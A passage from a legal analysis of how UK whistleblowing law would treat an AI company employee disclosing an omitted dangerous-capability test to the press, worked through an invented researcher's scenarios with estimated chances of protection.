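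Section 43J voids a confidentiality clause only to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. If a tribunal decides that going to a newspaper was unreasonable, the disclosure was not protected and the clause still applies to it. The worker has to sign or refuse the agreement, and later decide whether to speak, without knowing how a tribunal would rule. An employer that hears about a planned article may also ask the High Court for an injunction, so a judge may consider the matter long before a tribunal does.

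The *Employment Rights Act 2025* will add a second protection against gagging clauses by voiding any agreement that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. The government expects to bring this into force during 2027. There will be exceptions for some agreements, and existing agreements will not be affected. The protection will not cover AI safety concerns unrelated to harassment or discrimination.

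Under section 43B(3), a worker gets no protection if making the disclosure is itself a crime, however serious the wrongdoing it reveals and whoever receives it. The clearest danger is the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers government contractors as well as officials. It could therefore apply to an AI company's employee who works on a defence project and reveals damaging information about it. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former intelligence officer could not defend himself by arguing that his disclosures were in the public interest.

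Disclosing personal data is a more common risk. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to do so knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that controls the data. Unlike the official secrets rules, section 170 has defences for disclosures justified in the public interest and for some journalism. An engineer who gives a reporter customers' messages may therefore need one of those defences before her disclosure can qualify under section 43B. If she removes everything that identifies the customers, she should not need a defence.

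Section 43B(3) applies to a crime committed *by making* the disclosure. If an employee breaks into a server, an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and then lawfully tells a regulator what she found, the break-in alone does not stop the disclosure from qualifying. The employer can still dismiss her for the break-in, as *Bolton School* shows, and the police can investigate her.

### Claims by people other than the employer

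Part IVA restrains employers and the colleagues and agents who act for them, but it does not give a worker general immunity from being sued. If an engineer tells a newspaper that a named manager faked test results, the manager can sue her for defamation. She could defend herself by proving that the allegation is true, or that she reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The second defence resembles the tests in the ERA, but a different court would apply it, and she would have to prove it. A tribunal's finding that her disclosure was protected would not decide the defamation case.

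Customers could sue over the misuse of their personal data. A chip supplier whose confidential designs appeared in the documents could sue for breach of confidence or misuse of trade secrets. Section 43J does not help against the supplier, because it covers only agreements between a worker and her employer. She could argue that the public interest justified revealing the designs, but that would be hard if the story was about something else and the designs happened to be in the documents.

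Other companies can also refuse to hire her. Outside the NHS, which has its own rules for applicants, the ERA gives a job applicant no claim for being turned down as a whistleblower, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan*. She could bring a detriment claim against her old employer if it gave her a bad reference because of the disclosure, but she would probably have no claim against anyone if the new company had only read about the disclosure in the newspaper.

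## What must an AI employee show before speaking to a journalist?

Ruth is an invented safety researcher who works in London for an invented AI developer. In May her team tests whether a new model can help people with no hacking experience attack a replica of a hospital's computer network. With the model's help, 14 of 40 volunteers shut down the replica's patient monitors, while none of another 40 do so without it. In June the company puts the model on sale in Britain and California and publishes a safety report. In the report, the company describes five other tests and says the model did nothing dangerous in any of them, but leaves out the hospital test.

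Ruth wants to tell a newspaper, but her team tested a version without the final safeguards, and she doesn't know whether anyone repeated the test after the company added them. She also doesn't know who left the results out, or why.

As of early December 2026, no British tribunal was reported to have ruled on an AI safety disclosure, though many tribunal decisions get no coverage. The pending claim by the former DeepMind engineer concerns military use of AI, not the safety of a model. The estimates below therefore rest on the statute and on cases about other kinds of work. They are analysis, not legal advice, and the percentages are rough. Each percentage is the chance that a tribunal would find the disclosure protected, which is higher than Ruth's chance of winning a claim.

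### Facts, and how they put someone in danger

If Ruth tells a reporter only that her company is hiding how dangerous its model is, her claim to whistleblower protection will probably fail at the first step. A disclosure needs enough specific factual content to be capable of tending to show a relevant failure, according to theHRDIRECTOR magazine's summary of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018).

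A worker can report a real fact and still fail to meet the legal test. In Employment Cases Update's *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), a sales manager told her employer that it had no written contracts with some of the contractors who dispensed its products, and that this put patients at risk, but she did not explain how a missing contract could hurt a patient. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employment tribunal was entitled to treat the alleged risk as a general assertion rather than information, and to find that someone in her position, knowing what she knew, could not reasonably believe that the missing contracts put patients at risk.

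Like a missing contract, a passage missing from a safety report does not injure anyone by itself, so Ruth has to explain how the omission could lead to harm. She can say that 14 of 40 novices switched off patient monitors with the model's help, that the company is now selling the model, and that a hospital reading the safety report would see no reason to prepare for such attacks.

### Danger, broken promises and broken laws

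In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagined a very similar case in the United States. A company's own tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, but the company releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results in public. They thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, so they doubted that an employee would have any legal recourse if the company fired her for reporting it, even to a government agency.

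Ruth is better off because section 43B covers dangers to health or safety whether or not anyone has broken the law. But the information must tend to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about legal obligations, the EAT held that "likely" means more probable than not. The company would argue that a laboratory test shows only what might happen. Ruth could reply that she needs to show only that patients are in danger, not that an attack is likely, and that patients are already in danger if anyone can buy a tool that helps novices switch off their monitors. Her argument seems better, but the company would have the advantage if the model had merely scored well in a written exam on hacking.

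Some AI risks do not fit easily into this category. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, doubted that American protections based on public health would clearly cover the risks of AI persuasion. Ruth would face the same problem in Britain if she had found that the model was unusually good at changing people's votes.

She might also rely on a breach of a legal obligation. If the company had promised on its website to publish all its safety results, breaking that promise may be disgraceful without being unlawful. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that conduct can be immoral, undesirable or contrary to guidance without breaching a legal obligation. In *Blackbay Ventures Ltd T/A Chemistree v Gahir*, it also told tribunals to identify the source of the obligation except in obvious cases.

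A voluntary promise can gain legal force if the company repeats it in a contract with a customer, or uses it to mislead consumers or investors. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a complaint in which OpenAI employees argued that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. The paper notes that, awkwardly, this argument leaves staff with nothing to report if their company has made no promises.

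Foreign law may help Ruth more. Under section 43B(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the failure she discloses can be a breach of British law or of another country's law. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and forbids materially misleading statements about such risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the statute defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. If Ruth reasonably believes that her company is large enough to be covered and that attacks on hospitals could do that much harm, she can rely on a breach of California law before a London tribunal.

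She could add that the company deliberately concealed the results, but only if the results concern another relevant failure. Hiding a merely embarrassing result does not count. Her safest course is to put the danger to patients first and mention the possible breach of California law as an additional concern.

### Which statements could Ruth defend?

Under *Jackson*, Ruth must reasonably believe that each allegation, not just the gist, is substantially true. The table applies this to four things she might tell a reporter.

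| Statement | Evidence that would support it | Ruth's position |
|---|---|---|
| In May, 14 of 40 novices shut down the monitors with the model's help | The test log and her notes from the day | Strong, because she worked on the test |
| The published safety report leaves this test out | The whole report, including appendices and later versions | Strong, once she has read all of it |
| The model now on sale can do the same | A repeat of the test on the released version | Weak, because her team tested an earlier version |
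| Executives hid the results to protect the launch date | An email or meeting minutes giving that reason | Very weak, because she is guessing |

She should tell the reporter the first two things, leave out the last, and say that she does not know whether the released model behaves the same way. Admitting this need not weaken her argument about danger, because section 43B requires only that her information *tend to show* that the released model endangers people, and results from an earlier version can do that.

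Ruth should ask whether anyone repeated the hospital test on the final version, because the company will otherwise ask why she did not find out. After *Korashi*, a tribunal will expect an expert to look at the evidence available to her. She should keep any reply, and if nobody replies, that is useful evidence too.

Often no one at a company knows all the facts. Wilson and colleagues point out that whistleblowers at Boeing each saw particular hazards but did not know about one another, so none could give a full account of the company's negligence. At an AI developer, one team may run a test, another add the safeguards and a third write the safety report. Ruth can ask the other teams factual questions without accusing anyone.

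She may also want an independent opinion on whether 14 out of 40 is alarming. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets AI company staff consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. That limit matters because if Ruth sends an outside expert her company's results, British law would probably treat this as a wider disclosure, subject to the same conditions as telling a newspaper.

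### Shares and grants

Ruth should have little trouble with the bar on personal gain if she asks the newspaper for nothing. Her shares could even help her case, because a damaging article may cost her money if much of her pay is in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures suggesting that engineers at Anthropic receive roughly half their pay this way. The company would have a stronger argument if she had already accepted a job at a rival and been promised shares there.

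The AI Whistleblower Initiative also offers grants to help defend AI whistleblowers. No appeal court or tribunal appears to have decided whether hoping for such a grant counts as seeking personal gain. A tribunal would probably accept that someone who wants help with her legal bills did not speak out to get it.

### The email she needs to send

Precondition (c) requires an earlier disclosure of substantially the same information. Ruth's team sent the test results to its managers in a routine report in May, but after *Goode* she would be unwise to rely on it. The company had not yet published its safety report, so nobody could have told the managers that the safety report left the results out.

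She should write again once the safety report is out. Her email should give the results, say that the report omits them, and explain the danger to patients. It should also ask whether anyone has tested the released version and whether the company will correct the report. This creates a record of what she believed at the time and gives the company a fair chance to answer.

Ganz and Koch warn that American employers may deny protection to safety researchers on the ground that reporting risks is part of their job. Part IVA has no such exception. In *Kong*, the bank's head of financial audit made protected disclosures as part of her audit work.

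Ruth could instead rely on fear of retaliation, but she would need evidence about her own employer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), the three researchers said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts. Someone in OpenAI's London office might cite those dismissals, although the company denies they were retaliation. Ruth works for a different company, so they are very weak evidence of how her employer would treat her.

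### If she reports it and hears nothing

Suppose Ruth emails the head of safety in mid-June, writes again two weeks later and uses the company's whistleblowing hotline in July. Nobody gives her a proper answer. In August, with the model still on sale, she tells a reporter who specialises in computer security about the test and its omission.

Her disclosure would probably be protected (about a 75 per cent chance). She meets precondition (c), the danger is continuing, she has used the company's procedure, and she has told the reporter only what she can support. Two months also seems ample time to look up whether a test took place.

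The main risk for Ruth is that the tribunal thinks she should have gone to a regulator or an MP first, since Sir Patrick Elias described the media as a last resort. She could say that no regulator on the list is plainly responsible for the safety of AI models. But that would not explain why she did not write to an MP, and writing to one before calling the reporter would improve her chances.

Ruth's case could still succeed if she had a good reason for not using the hotline. Transformer criticised OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy because reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. If Ruth's employer did the same, she could reasonably prefer to write to a director.

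### If the company answers and she disagrees

The outcome now depends on the company's answer. Suppose the head of safety replies within a week that another team repeated the test on the released version, that only one of 40 volunteers succeeded, and that the company will add both results to the report. Suppose Ruth still thinks the safeguards are too weak. Her chance would fall to perhaps 15 per cent, because the company has dealt with what she reported. Like the underwriter in *Argence-Lafon*, she might also find it hard to show that her original belief was still reasonable.

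If the company replies only that managers have considered the matter and are comfortable, her chance is closer to 65 per cent, because she asked a factual question and the company avoided it.

The case is harder if the company accepts Ruth's results but disputes what they mean. Its experts might say that real hospitals have better defences than the replica, while Ruth might think that many do not. Specialists often disagree about AI risks, and a tribunal should not find her belief unreasonable merely because some disagree with her. She is also better placed than the underwriter, who was challenging drilling experts in their own field. But she must still show that it was reasonable to take a technical disagreement to a newspaper.

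Her best argument is that people outside the company cannot judge the dispute while the safety report omits the test. That would justify telling a reporter about the omission, but not claiming that her colleagues are reckless. If she also passes on the company's explanation, her account will be more accurate and fairer to her colleagues. Her chance here is about 45 per cent.

### If she expects the logs to disappear

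If Ruth skips the email because she thinks someone will delete the test logs, precondition (b) will help her only if she reasonably believes that telling her employer is likely to lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence. If the company automatically deletes all test logs after 90 days, her complaint would not be the cause. She would need a reason to think her complaint would prompt the deletion, such as knowing that a manager wiped the logs after a colleague complained about an earlier model.

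She also has to show that nobody is prescribed for the failure, but her company could argue that the Health and Safety Executive or the business secretary is.

Her chance on this precondition alone is about 20 per cent. It would rise to perhaps 45 per cent if she also had good evidence that the company would punish her for speaking up, since she could then rely on precondition (a). She would do better to tell an MP or a regulator quickly where the logs are and when they might disappear, because a newspaper can't order anyone to preserve them.

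### If she posts it on social media

If Ruth posts her accusation on the day the safety report appears, without first telling anyone at the company, her chance of being protected is about 5 per cent. She probably meets none of the preconditions, and even if she did meet one, she hasn't let the company answer a question that might have a simple answer.

If she posts after two months of silence from her managers, her chance of protection might be 35 per cent. She would then meet precondition (c), but would have to explain why she did not go to a reporter, who could have asked the company whether it had repeated the test. She could improve her chance by keeping the post short, linking to the safety report and admitting what she does not know, but calling the chief executive a liar would probably undo that improvement.

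### If she reveals how to carry out the attack

Suppose Ruth has reported the problem and waited, but then gives the reporter the exact prompts that the volunteers used to attack the replica hospital. The chance that the law protects her for disclosing the prompts is about 25 per cent, because they could help an attacker and the reporter can describe the results without them.

According to Wilson and colleagues, a company's safety testing process may be a trade secret if it gives the company a competitive advantage, but a finding that the model poses a substantial risk may not be one. Ruth can therefore describe what happened in the test without revealing how to repeat it.

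She might fairly argue that nobody will believe her without proof, and the best evidence of a dangerous capability is often dangerous itself. She could show the reporter a copy of the log with the prompts blacked out, but copying it still carries the employment risks seen in *Brandeaux*.

Disclosing the prompts could also be a crime. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program or electronic data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Ruth would hardly believe that if she gave the prompts to a careful reporter, but if she posted them online, a prosecutor might well argue that she did. A disclosure that is itself a crime cannot qualify for protection.

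If she sent the results on Monday and the prompts on Friday, she should ask the tribunal to assess the two disclosures separately, because *Blackbay* requires tribunals to identify each one. The first might then be protected even if the second was not. But the company could still say that it dismissed her for sending the prompts.

### If she relies on catastrophic risk

Suppose instead that Ruth tells nobody at work and goes straight to the newspaper, relying on section 43H. If she says only that models like this one could one day kill millions of people, her chance of protection is about 5 per cent, because she has given an opinion about the future with very little information to support it.

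If she reports the hospital test, her chance of being protected might be 25 per cent. A tribunal could accept that a tool for switching off patient monitors is exceptionally serious. It would probably have to hear experts who disagree about how easily anyone could attack a real hospital, and then decide for itself how serious the danger was.

The company's own documents could be her best evidence. Many AI developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities are too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. If her company had put this kind of hacking in its highest risk category, it would struggle to convince a tribunal that the danger was ordinary. She could also cite California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries as a comparison, though a British tribunal would not have to adopt it.

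Even then, she might fail the reasonableness test. Sending an email would have taken her five minutes, so unless an attack seemed imminent, she would need a good reason for not sending one.

### If she has already resigned

Ruth can still make a protected disclosure after leaving the company, because the EAT held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that the law also covers disclosures made after a job has ended. If she complained internally, got no answer and then resigned before speaking to the reporter, her chance of protection is 75 per cent, about the same as if she had stayed.

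However, she has less to claim for, because an interview she gives after resigning cannot be the reason she lost her job. She could bring a detriment claim if the company responded by giving her a bad reference or cancelling shares she had already earned. In 2024, as Bullock and Arnold describe, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or else lose their vested equity. It apologised and promised not to enforce those terms.

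A similar dispute reached London in autumn 2026. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that some DeepMind researchers were protesting against a clause that banned them for life from criticising the company. Google said it would drop such restrictions for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. The next day Breese reported that a Google executive had told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, had already spoken publicly despite the clause.

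If Ruth had signed such a clause, section 43J would make it void so far as it prevented a protected disclosure. The clause might still stop her from saying that her old employer had lost its way or that its executives cared only about money, because those are opinions. A promise like Google's is therefore useful to former staff whose criticism falls outside whistleblowing law, though an amended contract would give them more security.

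### What does the published guidance advise?

*A Tech Workers Guide to Whistleblowing*, written by the Whistleblowing International Network with the charities Protect and The Signals Network, has the fullest guidance for someone like Ruth. It advises workers to make notes as events happen, record the dates of the wrongdoing and of any retaliation, and follow up conversations in writing. It also suggests writing down why the information is in the public interest, which is good advice because a tribunal has to decide what Ruth believed when she spoke, possibly years earlier.

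The guide tells workers not to forward work emails to private accounts, and suggests photographing a file or noting where it is instead of downloading it. Noting the location is much safer, because a photograph of a confidential test log is still a copy, and Ruth's employer could treat taking the photograph as misconduct.

The Whistleblowing International Network's guide recommends taking legal advice before making any disclosure and talking to a lawyer before a journalist. It also suggests considering whether to find a new job first. That may protect Ruth's income, but if she spends five months applying for jobs while she believes patients are in danger, the company will question how urgent she thought the danger was. The guide gives a three-month deadline for tribunal claims, but that is out of date for most treatment since 1 October 2026.

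A worker who is unsure what a regulator covers can ask it a hypothetical question, anonymously if necessary. According to the guide, a two-page summary may work better than a huge pile of documents. Staying anonymous may prevent retaliation, but makes it harder to prove later that the employer knew who had spoken.

Before an interview, Ruth should look into the reporter's record with whistleblowers. She should agree with the reporter how the article will describe her, when it will appear and what material it may use. She should assume that nothing is off the record unless the reporter has expressly agreed that it is. The guide says information given to the press must be substantially true, which is stricter than the law's requirement that she reasonably believe it is.

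Guidance written for AI workers is mostly American and can mislead someone in London. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American AI laws protect disclosures to the public, because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. A London researcher who read only their guide might conclude that she could never safely speak to a reporter. She could also make the opposite mistake and go to a reporter too soon. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for urgent and significant concerns. It might get the quickest response, but an employee in Britain who starts there must prove the most to be legally protected.
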